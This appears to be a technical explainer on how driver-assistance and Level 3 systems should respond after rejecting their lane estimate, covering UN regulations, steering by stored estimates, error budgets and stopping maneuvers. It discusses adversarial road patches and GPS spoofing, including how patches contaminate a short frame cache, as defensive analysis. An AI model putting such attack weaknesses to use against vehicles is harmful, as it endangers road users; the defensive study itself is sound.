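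Rejecting a lane estimate can also defensibly be read as an ordinary failure. One of the regulation's examples of a failure is the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path (2.11.1), and a system that rejects its lane estimate has arguably lost such data, even though the camera still works. The choice between the two readings matters little in practice, because a failure also requires an immediate takeover request (5.4.2.3) and the ten-second minimum still applies. After a failure, the system must additionally show a failure signal (6.4.1), and the driver cannot reactivate it until the failure is gone (6.2.3).

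If a missing certificate counted as a severe failure, the system could start a minimal-risk maneuver at once and brake harder than 4 m/s². But the definition requires a "very low probability of occurrence", comparable to the breakdown of an electronic control unit (2.11.3), and missing certificates are far too common to meet this standard. The failure of a single sensor qualifies only if something else also impairs safe operation. The manufacturer must also declare which severe failures will trigger an immediate maneuver (5.4.4.1.2), so it could not leave that decision to the software during a drive.

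The case for classifying abstention as a severe failure is stronger if the system has also lost every other basis for steering, for instance because it has no usable map and its last trusted estimate is too old. A manufacturer could treat abstention as an unplanned event at first and declare this combined loss a severe failure, but it would have to show that the combination is very rare. Even then, the regulation permits an immediate maneuver but does not require one.

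For a Level 2 system, a missing certificate looks most like a system boundary, because the manufacturer sets the boundaries and the system can check in each frame whether it has a certificate. Under this reading, the system can also resume by itself when the certificate returns. If a missing certificate were instead treated as a failure of the whole system, the system would switch off until the driver turned it on again.

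| Reading | First response | Automatic stop | Return to steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, unplanned event | Takeover request on detection | After 10 s at the earliest | Driver reactivates; after a minimal-risk maneuver, only at the next engine start |
| Level 3, ordinary failure | Immediate takeover request and failure signal | After 10 s at the earliest | As above, once the failure is gone |
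| Level 3, severe failure | Minimal-risk maneuver permitted at once | Immediately | After the maneuver, only at the next engine start |
| Level 2, system boundary | Stand-by and immediate notice | Only if the driver is unavailable | Automatic return possible |
| Level 2, failure of the whole system | Gradual reduction if safe, then off | Only if the driver is unavailable | Driver switches it on again |

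If a system cannot detect one of its declared boundaries, the manufacturer must document this and justify why the system is still safe (5.3.5.4). Suppose a manufacturer declares that its system works only on roads without deceptive markings. No patch detector catches every patch, so the manufacturer would need to explain what protects the car when a patch goes undetected.

The manufacturer must also report at least once a year how often the system deactivated itself, with separate counts for failures, exceeded boundaries and other causes (7.2.3.1). If the manufacturer counts missing certificates and patch alarms together with every other exceeded boundary, a series of attacks could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless cases. Separate counts would be more informative, and the regulation allows the manufacturer to agree on them with the authority.

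The rules against tampering probably don't cover road patches. In Regulation 171, they concern unauthorized changes to the system's software and hardware (5.1.3), and a road patch changes neither. The general safety duty in Regulation 157 is more relevant, because it prohibits a Level 3 system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable (5.1.1). Researchers have publicly demonstrated road patches since 2021, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable.

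### Steering without a trusted lane estimate

A Level 3 system that rejects its estimate of where the lane is must still keep the car in the lane for at least ten seconds, unless the driver takes over sooner or there has been a severe failure. Paragraph 5.4.3 requires the system to continue operating, but not to use the rejected estimate. It could instead steer by a map and its measured position, by barriers detected with radar, by the paths of other vehicles, or by a hold. In practice, the system therefore needs another source of guidance that lasts at least ten seconds. A system that steers only by its camera and has no usable hold could not abstain without breaking the rule.

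The rules explicitly set a similar requirement for Level 2 systems on roads without lane markings, where the system must use other information to determine its path reliably (6.1.4.1). The manufacturer must also declare which substitutes for lane markings the system uses, such as road edges, curbs or parked cars (9.1.8).

The wording on minimal-risk maneuvers is harder to apply to a road patch. If a Level 3 car cannot reach a safer stopping place, it must stop in its current lane or, where the markings are not visible, follow "an appropriate trajectory" that takes account of traffic and the road (5.5.1). A patch may leave markings visible but false. Read literally, the rule would require the car to stop within a lane the system cannot locate. It makes more sense to treat markings the system cannot verify as if they were not visible.

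A Level 3 system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk maneuver, for example to reach a hard shoulder (5.2.3.1), but it may do so only if the change reduces the risk (5.2.6.5.2.1). A system that can't reliably identify its own lane can rarely establish that, so it will more likely stop without changing lanes.

At Level 2, one paragraph defines stand-by as producing no steering output, but paragraph 5.3.7.1.4 forbids a sudden loss of steering support at a boundary if the driver is not steering and a front tire starts to cross a lane marking. The system must then continue to assist as far as possible and give a clear warning. However, it needs a correct lane estimate to detect the crossing, and the lane-departure warning in the Camry test lacked one. A system that continues its support only after detecting a crossing may therefore never provide it.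 A safer design would reduce steering gradually after every abstention, whether or not it detects a crossing.

### Amendments since 2025

Several changes to Regulation 171 affect what happens when a Level 2 system abstains. A set of amendments called the 01 series became binding on September 26, 2025, after six months in which no country objected (United Nations, 2025). According to MLIT's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), a briefing by Japan's transport ministry, the series added rules for highway use of hands-off lane keeping and lane changes started by the system. Japan planned to apply the new rules to new models from September 2029 and to models already in production from September 2031.

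A driver whose hands are off the wheel must still watch the road, and under certain conditions the system must ask the driver to take the wheel. But if the system abstains without warning, the driver needs extra time to reach it.

The wording on system boundaries is also changing. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted two supplements in May 2026 and sent them to a vote planned for November, according to the *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The supplement to the 01 series would require the system to leave active mode at a boundary except while it is responding to an unavailable driver, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The supplement to the original text would amend the same paragraph and the one on steering support (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the supplements are approved in November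 and the same six-month objection period applies, the changes would take effect around mid-2027.

The exception makes sense because a car with an unresponsive driver needs steering until it stops. For a car with an attentive driver, the new wording could restrict a hold more tightly, since steering by an older estimate is still active steering. The manufacturer could present a short hold as part of ending assistance in a controllable way, but a long one would be harder to justify.

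The supplement to the 01 series would also extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads. These have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a barrier between opposing traffic, with no intersections or crossings at road level. The system would have to ask the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least 7 s before such a road ends. The system can plan that request from a map, but the driver gets no such notice when it abstains suddenly. In the working party, China's expert called the concept incompatible with the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring.

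GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that a further set of amendments to Regulation 171, the 02 series, passed in June 2026, along with a new UN regulation on automated driving systems in general. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the 02 series as covering maneuvers that the system starts itself away from highways or while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Norway had expressed concern that these extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Drivers may be less prepared for the system to abstain when it does more by itself.

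According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new general regulation, number 185, applies to cars, vans, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, and the final revisions before its adoption included changes to the fallback requirements. Regulation 171 took about six months from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, Regulation 185 would take effect around the start of 2027. A designer of a new Level 3 system would then have to check the fallback rules in Regulation 185 as well as the ten-second sequence in Regulation 157.

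The paragraphs of Regulation 157 cited here belong to its 01 series, in force since January 2023. Their exact wording may have changed since then. EU Monitor lists the regulation among those up for amendment in June 2025, and the working party sent another supplement to the June 2026 vote.

### Rules in the United States

The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement behind these regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own cars against federal safety standards without prior government approval. Those standards have not traditionally included equivalents to the ten-second minimum or the ban on reactivation. A US designer has therefore had more freedom to stop the car early or to cancel a request when lane perception is certified again, but may have to defend that choice after a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can also order a recall if a car has a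 safety defect.

The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members also established a global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. Such a regulation applies in a country only once that country adopts it into its own law.

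## Steering by the last trusted lane estimate

A hold is the simplest way to keep steering after abstention, because it needs no other source of information about the road. The system saves its recent lane estimates. When it stops trusting the current one, it picks a saved estimate, corrects it for how far the car has moved and turned since, and steers by the result until a time limit runs out.

Engineers developed holds for ordinary camera trouble. *Development of Lane estimator using the vehicle's kinematic motion* explains that backlight, changing illumination and missing paint interrupt the lane reading, and that frequent cancellations inconvenience drivers. An attack adds a difficulty because some of the saved estimates may already be false.

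### Moving a stored lane forward

A stored estimate describes the lane as seen from where the car was at the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Research on Lane a Compensation Method Based on Multi-Sensor Fusion*, represent the middle of the lane by a curve

*f*(*x*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x* + *c*₂*x*² + *c*₃*x*³,

where *x* is the distance ahead and *f*(*x*) the distance to the left. The first coefficient is the car's offset from the middle, the second is the angle between car and lane, and the other two describe how the lane bends. Suppose the car has since moved forward by *X* and left by *Y*, and has turned left through a small angle *ψ*. Seen from its new position, the lane has approximately

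- an offset of *f*(*X*) − *Y*,
- a heading of *f*′(*X*) − *ψ*, and
- a curvature of *f*″(*X*).

For example, a car on a straight road is 0.10 m right of the middle of the lane and parallel to it when the system saves an estimate. Over the next 15 m, the car turns steadily left by a total of 0.4°, which moves it about 0.05 m left. The updated estimate puts it 0.05 m right of the middle, pointing 0.4° left. The controller can correct that heading without a new image.

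Li and colleagues measure the car's motion every 10 ms with a gyroscope and an accelerometer, and correct the sensors' drift with GPS every 500 ms. In simulation at 25 m/s, with a camera that failed every 10 s, the predicted offset stayed within 0.02 m of the true reading and the heading within 0.0004 radians (0.02°). The method also gave good results in a test car at 60 to 70 km/h, on straights and on bends with radii of 250 m and 400 m. These tests covered short gaps, and Li and colleagues warn that accuracy declines in long ones. They also suggest that about 1 s of prediction gives a driver enough time to take over, even on a bend, which is optimistic compared with the 2.5 s reaction time used in the road-patch studies.

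Other versions differ mainly in when they stop predicting and how they treat bends. The lane tracker in *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018) repeats its previous estimate when no measurement arrives, but only while that estimate passes a validity check, and it reports no lane in places such as intersections. Song, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Lane Tracking Algorithm Using Ego-Motion Estimator for Fail-Safe Operation*, also predict how the curvature changes with distance, which improved accuracy far ahead of the car. Their method is meant to keep the car in its lane during a minimal-risk maneuver. According to a review table on Encyclopedia.pub, another motion-based method predicts for about 3 s with a lateral error of 0.15 m.

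### The uncertainty-based design for OpenPilot

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) adds a simple hold to OpenPilot as part of a defense against road patches. It builds on simulations in *WIP*, a short preliminary study by Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in which OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped before the car reached the patch or began to drift.

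OpenPilot's planner at the time averaged the left line, the right line and a path that the network predicted directly, using the confidence scores as weights. When a patch lowered the confidence in the lines, the planner relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had also bent.

The 2021 design instead treats low confidence as a sign of an attack or severe noise. Its main steps are:

1. Estimate the data uncertainty, which comes from noise in the image. For each of 192 points along a lane line, the network outputs a position and a variance.
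2. Estimate the model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the network's training. The system runs the network 20 times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it at a rate of 0.2, and measures how much the 20 answers vary.
3. Add the two variances. If the data uncertainty at a point is 0.3 m and the model uncertainty 0.4 m, the total is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m.
4. Save the frame's output in a cache of the latest seven frames, which at 20 frames a second covers 0.35 s. If confidence is below a threshold, use the lane points from the most confident frame in the cache.
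5. Widen the safety margin along each lane line by the total uncertainty, toward the middle of the lane. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two margins usually meet somewhere ahead and leave a roughly triangular safe area.
6. Plan a path from these cautious lines and blend it with OpenPilot's usual path. The lower the confidence, the more the cautious path counts.
7. Brake at the maximum permitted deceleration while confidence stays below the threshold, down to a minimum speed. The steering controller also penalizes paths that come close to the edges of the safe area.

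The design's pseudocode needs correcting before anyone implements it. The condition in Algorithm 1 appears to be reversed. It returns OpenPilot's ordinary path when confidence is below the threshold, which would switch off the cautious planner during an attack. The accompanying text describes the opposite. The braking formula in Algorithm 2 takes the smaller of the reduced speed and the minimum speed, but it should take the larger so that the speed doesn't fall below the minimum.

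The rule for combining the two lines also has an odd consequence. It gives each line a weight according to the other line's uncertainty, so the path moves toward the more certain line. Suppose the lines are 1.8 m to either side and the left one is 1.5 times as uncertain as the right. The weights are then 0.4 and 0.6, and close to the car, where the added margins are small, the path runs

0.6 × 1.8 m − 0.4 × 1.8 m = 0.36 m

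to the right of the middle. That exceeds the 0.27 m limit derived earlier. Blending with the usual path and the controller's penalties would reduce the shift, but a patch that blurred only one line could still push the car toward the other.

### What the simulations tested

The first tests used recorded images from a straight highway and a simple model of the car's motion at 20 m/s. The original OpenPilot drifted more than 1.5 m under attack, and the modified version reduced this by about 66.8%. Adding the cache to the other changes reduced the drift further. The recordings fixed the car's speed, so these tests could not include braking.

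The second set used a driving simulator in which steering and braking both affected the next image. The researchers placed patches 40, 80 or 120 m along the road and let the attack alter between 25% and 100% of each patch's pixels. The original system drifted 0.8 to 1.2 m and the modified one 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91%. All the modified runs therefore stayed within the 0.735 m highway margin, though a drift of 0.4 m would exceed the 0.285 m margin on a local road.

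These results support the combination of measures but are weaker evidence for the hold itself, because the simulator tests do not separate the cache's contribution from that of braking or the cautious planner. The straight road also favors a cache, since an old lane estimate remains nearly correct there. The patches came from the existing attack on OpenPilot and were not optimized against the modified system.

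The design also omits the correction for the car's motion. It uses the chosen frame's lane points unchanged, with the current frame's uncertainties. In 0.35 s at 20 m/s the car travels 7 m, which hardly matters if it is driving straight along the lane. But if the patch has already turned the car by 1°, the old frame still shows it pointing along the lane. This causes an error of 0.52 m at a target point 30 m ahead, which the controller does not correct because the old frame doesn't show the turn.

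### How a patch contaminates the cache

A car at 20 m/s takes 4.8 s to cross a 96 m patch, the length used in one of the simulations, so a 0.35 s cache soon holds only affected frames. This may happen before the car reaches the patch. In the preliminary study, the patch began at about 40 m and confidence had already fallen when the car was at about 30 m. At 20 m/s, the car would cover the remaining 10 m in 0.5 s, which is longer than the cache. The cache can reduce the effect of such an attack at its start, but after that the car has to rely on the cautious planner and the brakes.

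Other patch attacks also last long enough to defeat a short cache. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), patches misled vision-language driving models for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, about the length of the 2021 cache. The study concludes that filtering over time is ineffective against such attacks. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a patch attack steered a driving agent along routes the attacker chose. Four of the attacks failed against a defense that smooths suspicious image regions, but even in those the car completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route.

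Selecting the most confident frame creates a separate weakness. If a patch keeps confidence above the threshold, the design never uses its cache. A separate patch detector would not fully solve this. If the cache holds a clean frame with a confidence of 0.85 and a patched one with 0.95 when the detector fires, the rule selects the patched frame. Confidence can indicate that a frame is doubtful, but age is a better guide to whether it is clean, because a patch cannot affect an image taken before the patch came into view.

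### Finding an estimate from before the patch

A longer cache helps only if the system also stops overwriting it. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for drones and small ground vehicles that records the vehicle's state in consecutive time windows and keeps the last complete window. When an attack detector fires, the system stops recording and discards the current window. It then calculates the present state from the previous window, using the control inputs and a model of the vehicle's motion.

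The window is long enough for the detector to catch even a slow, stealthy attack within it. The end of the saved window can still be contaminated if an attack begins just before that window closes and the detector fires just after the next one opens. A system could avoid this by using the *start* of the saved window, which is always at least one full window old.

For lane keeping, a simpler rule would be to use a lane estimate that predates the alarm by more than the longest expected detection delay. A test that catches a patch in half of all frames has an average delay of 0.7 s, but the delay can be much longer, so going back 0.7 s would often not be enough. If the system uses a cumulative sum, it can go back to the last moment when the score was zero, which is the usual estimate of when a change began, and then somewhat further in case the test missed the first affected frames.

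The stored estimates can also help date the attack. Once the system projects them all forward to the present, clean estimates should agree on where the lane is, and a sudden disagreement suggests when the patch took effect. *AD²* (2026) uses a related idea in a detector that looks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive moments. A patch that bends the estimated lane very gradually would be harder to date this way, because each false estimate would differ little from the one before.

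Demasked Smoothing takes 2.2 s per image, but a system could still use it to certify occasional frames in the background and keep the lane estimate from the latest one that passed. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 66 m before each certificate was ready, so the stored estimate would be useful only if it reached well beyond that distance.

An older estimate therefore covers less of the road ahead. The 2021 design relies on OpenPilot planning about 100 m ahead. At 30 m/s, an estimate that is 1 s old covers only the next 70 m, and by the time it is 3.3 s old, the car has passed the end of it. If the design also requires that no part of the patch was visible when the camera took the image, the estimate covers only the road before the patch. Beyond that point, the hold has to rely on the assumption that the lane continues as before.

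The results from robotic vehicles do not show that a hold is precise enough to keep a car in its lane. Dash and colleagues' method recovered 93% of attacked missions, but a mission counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination. They compared it with an earlier method that ignored every sensor after an alarm, including those not under attack. With that earlier method, a drone meant to fly at 10 m climbed to 18 m. A car in a hold should therefore reject only the camera's lane estimate and keep using its speed and turning measurements as long as nothing suggests they are false.

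Returning to live estimates requires just as much care. OpenPilot's network also uses earlier frames, so its output could remain wrong briefly after the patch has left the picture. One remedy would be to reset this memory before the hold ends.

### How long a hold lasts

Even a clean estimate becomes less accurate as the car moves on. If the estimated direction of the lane is wrong by a small angle *θ*, a car at speed *v* drifts sideways at a speed of *vθ*. If the lane's true curvature differs from the prediction by *Δκ*, the lane moves away from the car with an acceleration of *v*²*Δκ*. After time *t*, the error of the hold is

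*e* = *θvt* + ½*v*²*Δκt*²,

with *θ* in radians.

Take a heading error of 0.2°, or 0.0035 radians. At 30 m/s the car drifts by 0.105 m each second, so on a straight road the 0.735 m margin lasts about 7 s. Now suppose the road enters a curve with a radius of 2,000 m that the stored estimate did not predict. The curvature difference is 1/2,000 = 0.0005 per meter, which gives

0.735 = 0.105*t* + 0.225*t*²,

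and the margin lasts only about 1.6 s. The curve is a gentle one, requiring a sideways acceleration of just 0.45 m/s².

Both terms depend only on *vt*, the distance the car has traveled. A given hold therefore covers a fixed distance, and halving the speed doubles the time it lasts. The table assumes that the heading error and the unforeseen curve push the car toward the same side.

| Situation, with a heading error of 0.2° | Distance | Time at 30 m/s | Time at 15 m/s |
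|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 211 m | 7.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Unforeseen curve, 2,000 m radius | 48 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
| Same curve, stored offset wrong by 0.214 m | 39 m | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Unforeseen curve, 900 m radius | 33 m | 1.1 s | 2.2 s |

The third row adds an error in the car's starting position, using the systematic error of the lane-offset model in *Machine Learning-Based Lane Detection and Lateral Offset Estimation Model* (Karuppiah Loganathan, Poovalappil and colleagues, 2025). The model also had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.135 m. A hold based on one frame keeps that frame's error, so combining several trusted frames would be better.

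All these times run from when the camera took the stored image, not from when the system abstained. If the chosen estimate is already 1 s old when the system abstains, the 7 s on a straight road leave 6 s of steering.

The curve rows are pessimistic in two respects. First, the curve starts at the car, whereas a good estimate would include any bend within its range. If the estimate is correct for 100 m and the curve of 2,000 m radius starts just beyond that, the margin lasts 4.4 s. Second, the curve begins abruptly. If the road instead tightens evenly to a 2,000 m radius over the first 100 m from the car, the margin lasts 2.7 s.

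If the gyroscope reads 0.1° per second too high or too low, the heading error grows during the hold and adds ½*vbt*² to the total, where *b* is the gyroscope error in radians per second. On the straight road at 30 m/s, this alone would cut the 7 s to 3.7 s. Driving slowly helps less than it does with the other two errors, because this one builds up with time.

Real interruptions often outlast these times. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 production models and measured how long each car's display showed the lane as lost. Honda's outages had a median of 3 to 4 s. Hyundai's had a median of 5 s on clear markings and 14 s on faded ones, and Toyota's averaged about 12 s when something hid the markings. On faded markings, 63% of Hyundai's outages were still going on when the one-minute clip ended, so they lasted longer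 than recorded. A hold could bridge many of Honda's outages but would often run out during Hyundai's and Toyota's.

The hold also falls short of Regulation 157's ten-second wait, during which a car at 30 m/s covers 300 m. Even with a perfect starting position and a straight road, the heading error would have to stay below 0.735/300 radians, or 0.14°. A designer can't count on a straight road, so a Level 3 system needs more than a hold.

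The time limit on steering by the last trusted lane estimate should depend on the road. The system could calculate how far the vehicle might drift sideways, given the worst plausible heading error and the sharpest curve likely on that type of road, and stop using the estimate before the drift reaches the lateral margin. On a highway where unforeseen curves might have a radius of 900 m, that would allow barely a second.

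### Other sources of lane position

A map removes the largest error in the formula, because it shows bends beyond the range of the stored estimate. Dash and colleagues put the typical error of inexpensive GPS receivers at 5 m, which is too large to place a car within its lane but small enough to find the start of a curve. If the system expects the curve of 2,000 m radius 5 m too early or too late, the heading error grows by 5/2,000 radians, or 0.14°. Added to the original 0.2°, this uses up the margin in 4.1 s instead of 1.6 s.

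To steer for longer, the system must also know its position within the lane, which requires more precise positioning and a map that records each lane. Sato and colleagues considered this approach for detecting road patches, but noted that such maps are costly to build and maintain, and that positioning errors would cause mismatches between the map and the camera even without an attack. They still thought maps more feasible for Level 2 cars than lidar, which measures distances with laser light and can recognize lane markings by how strongly they reflect it. In 2021, a lidar unit for automated driving typically cost at least $4,000.

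*SafeDrive* (Sattar and Mo, 2017) uses the car's location to retrieve another image of the same road when the camera cannot find the markings. It looks for the lane in that image and then aligns it with the current view. An image taken before an attacker laid the patch would show the true lane, although the patch could still disturb the alignment.

The system can also steer by the path of the car ahead, using radar or communication between cars. That path reveals an upcoming bend without a map. However, Li and colleagues note that the method depends on knowing the path accurately, and the car ahead may also change lanes or take an exit. On an open road there may be no car to follow. Sato and colleagues designed their attack for this situation, with at least 5 to 9 s of clear road ahead.

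Attackers could affect each of these sources, though usually not with a road patch alone:

| Source | What it adds to a hold | How an attacker could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Map with satellite positioning | Upcoming curves, and lane position if precise enough | Transmit false satellite signals |
| Lidar | A live reading of markings and barriers | Send false laser signals |
| Car ahead | The path of the road beyond the stored estimate | Mislead that car with the same patch, or drive it |
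| Gyroscope | The car's turning since the stored image | Direct sound at the sensor |

Researchers have demonstrated attacks that use false satellite signals, false laser signals, and sound that disrupts motion sensors. Combining any of these with a road patch takes more equipment and more careful timing than laying the patch alone. The car ahead offers the least protection because the patch may steer both cars the same way if they use the same lane-keeping system.

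A second source also has to be independent of the rejected lane estimate. Some positioning systems described by Li and colleagues combine GPS and a digital map with a front camera. If that camera corrects the car's position using the same false lane lines, the map will appear to confirm them. During a hold, the system would have to calculate the car's position without the camera, starting from a point before the patch took effect.

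Slowing down extends a hold without any extra sensor. On the straight road in the example, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s stops in 112.5 m, well within the usable 211 m. With the unforeseen 2,000 m curve, the hold covers only 48 m, and the car would leave its lane still traveling at about 23 m/s.

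## Slowing down and stopping without the driver

A hold covers only a limited distance, so if nobody takes over, the system has to slow or stop the car while it can still steer. It can do this in several ways, which differ in how much information about the road they need and how much danger they create for the traffic behind.

### From limp mode to the hard shoulder

The mildest response is to reduce speed and keep steering. Many cars already have a limp mode, which restricts speed or gears after a fault so that the driver can still reach a garage. In *Vehicle Safe-Mode, Limp-Mode in the Service of Cyber Security*, Dagan, Marchetti and colleagues (2017) proposed using limp mode when a car detects a cyberattack. They noted that ending the restriction should be hard for the attacker but not for the driver. The 2021 defense for OpenPilot works similarly, braking to a minimum speed while confidence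 is low.

The other responses stop the car. A standard from ISO (2024) sets out a framework for classifying minimal-risk maneuvers and choosing between them. It covers the two simplest, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2), according to *ISO 23793-1:2024*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh. A second part, on the road-shoulder stop (type 3), is in preparation. The published part does not cover how a system detects that it needs a maneuver, so it gives no guidance on when to abstain.

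| Response | What the system must know | Danger to following traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed and keep steering | Lane position for as long as the car moves | A slow car in fast traffic |
| Straight stop | Whether the road ahead is straight and clear | Braking, then a stationary car that may block two lanes |
| In-lane stop | Lane position until standstill | Braking, then a stationary car in one lane |
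| Road-shoulder stop | Lane position, traffic in the lanes to cross, and free space on the shoulder | A lane change, then little danger |

When a system has rejected its lane estimate, stopping in a straight line works only on a straight road. In a bend of radius *R*, a car that brakes in a straight line over a distance *s* ends up *s*²/(2*R*) from its lane. With a radius of 900 m and a stopping distance of 112.5 m, that is 7 m, or about two lane widths. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a maneuver that ignores the car's surroundings should not be called "minimal-risk", even if it happens to end well.

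The shoulder is usually the safest place to stop, but reaching it requires the most perception. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had already hit. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and pulled to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to a maneuver meant to improve safety, which the car made without having detected the person under it. A road patch causes a different fault, but a car with unreliable camera input is also less able to check that its path to the shoulder is clear.

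### How far the system has to steer

A car that brakes from speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* stops after a time *v*/*a* and a distance *v*²/(2*a*). At 4 m/s², the level that Regulation 157 sets as the aim for a minimal-risk maneuver, this gives:

- from 30 m/s (108 km/h), 7.5 s and 112.5 m
- from 20 m/s (72 km/h), 5 s and 50 m

The system has to keep the car in its lane over the whole distance. Apart from gyroscope drift, the error of a hold depends only on the distance traveled, so a hold that stays accurate for a distance *D* is enough to stop from any speed up to √(2*aD*). If the stored image is half a second old when braking starts, the car has already traveled part of *D*, so the limit is lower. The table uses the highway distances from the previous section, which assume a heading error of 0.2°.

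| Road ahead | Distance the hold covers | Highest speed for a stop, fresh image | Image 0.5 s old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 211 m | 41 m/s | 39 m/s |
| Unforeseen curve, 2,000 m radius | 48 m | 19.6 m/s | 17.7 m/s |
| Unforeseen curve, 900 m radius | 33 m | 16.2 m/s | 14.4 m/s |

A stop from 20 m/s therefore narrowly fails in the gentler curve, where the car is still moving at about 4 m/s when it touches the line. Local roads leave less room. With a margin of 0.285 m and an unforeseen bend of 200 m radius, the hold covers only 10 m, enough to stop from 9 m/s (32 km/h).

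A gyroscope error of *b* radians per second adds *bv*³/(6*a*²) to the sideways drift by the time the car stops. For an error of 0.1° per second, that is 0.15 m when stopping from 20 m/s and 0.49 m from 30 m/s. With the 0.39 m from the heading error, a car stopping from 30 m/s ends up 0.88 m off course, so it would cross the line even on a straight highway.

A stop by hold alone is therefore reasonable at moderate speed, or at high speed if the road is known to stay straight and the gyroscope is accurate. The stored lane estimate can show that the road is straight only as far as the estimate reaches. If it covered 100 m when the camera took the image and is now 1 s old, the car can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 25 m/s. To stop from 30 m/s on an ordinary highway, the system needs a second source of lane position or at least a map of the bends. A map that gives the start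 of the 2,000 m curve to within 5 m extends the hold to 123 m, which is enough for the stop if the image is no more than about a third of a second old.

### LD3, a defense that stops the car in its lane

The most complete published test of such a stop comes from a defense against a different attack. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents this defense, LD3, for driverless cars that steer by their position on a detailed map. The cars estimate that position by combining satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors. An attack called FusionRipper sends false satellite signals, waits until the estimate starts to follow them, and then increases the false shift every second. The car keeps correcting toward the apparent middle of its lane, so a false shift to the left moves the real car to the right.

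LD3 uses the camera's lane lines as a check. For each new lane reading, it calculates the car's distance from the middle of the lane twice, once from the map position and once from the camera. A cumulative sum then adds up the disagreement:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + |*D*ₘₐₚ − *D*꜀ₐₘ| − *b*).

The researchers set *b* to 0.6 m, because the two distances never differed by that much in normal driving, and set the alarm to go off when *S* exceeded 0.1 m. A single difference of more than 0.7 m triggers the alarm, as do three differences of 0.64 m in a row.

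After an alarm, LD3 does the following:

1. It replaces the planned path with the middle of the current lane and plans to brake at 4 m/s².
2. It adds up how far from the middle each source has recently placed the car.
3. It treats the source with the larger total as less certain. The uncertainty of the map position is *λ*√(Σ*D*ₘₐₚ/Σ*D*꜀ₐₘ) + (1 − *λ*)*P*ₘₐₚ, where *P*ₘₐₚ is the uncertainty that the positioning software itself reports and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The formula for the camera swaps the two sources.
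4. A Kalman filter, a standard method that gives less weight to uncertain measurements, combines the two distances, and the car steers by the result until it stops.

If the map position has placed the car four times as far from the middle as the camera has, then with *λ* = 1 the uncertainties are √4 = 2 for the map position and √¼ = 0.5 for the camera. In a simple average weighted by certainty, the map position would count for a fifth and the camera for four fifths. An attacker who wants to push the car out quickly has to report large deviations, which reduce the false source's influence.

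Shen and colleagues chose to have the car stop in its lane because this ends the attack soonest. Pulling over would require the position estimate that the car has just flagged as unreliable, and driving on would give the attacker more time.

### What the LD3 tests showed

The first tests used recorded sensor data from 562 attacks, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways, at average speeds of 9.5 to 26.3 m/s. Without a defense, more than 98% of the attacks succeeded. LD3 detected all of them with no false alarms, and on average the car was less than 0.5 m off center at detection. SAVIOR, an earlier defense that predicts the car's motion from its controls, did little better than guessing. On a route with many turns, the type of motion model it uses was off by an average of 1.08 m after 1 s. This error is a concern for any hold that relies on steering commands instead of a gyroscope.

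The car also came to a stop inside its lane in all 562 cases, although in four of them it first moved more than 0.7 m off center, enough to touch the line. Stops took about 7 s on highways, where the car was traveling at 27.3 m/s on average at detection. Braking alone did not make up for a false lane position at highway speed. When the car braked as hard as allowed but kept steering by the falsified position, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway recording still pushed it past the attacker's goal of 1.9 m, even though the system had detected every attack.

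Shen and colleagues then ran the defense in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo in a simulator and Autoware on a real test vehicle. The simulation used three roads, one of them at two speeds, for a total of four scenarios, with ten runs of each scenario per defense setting. The real vehicle drove in a marked lane 3.5 m wide in a parking lot, with three attacked runs at each speed. The table gives the largest distance from the middle of the lane, averaged where there were several runs.

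| Test | LD3 | Braking, steering by the false position | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, range over four scenarios | 0.43–0.69 m | 0.90–1.69 m | 0.97–7.94 m |
| Real vehicle, 2 m/s | 0.27 m | Not tested | 2.23 m |
| Real vehicle, 4 m/s | 0.36 m | Not tested | 2.59 m |

With LD3, the simulated car always stopped in its lane, and the real car stopped within 0.1 m of the middle. When the real car drove without LD3, the researchers had to stop it by remote control before it hit a curb.

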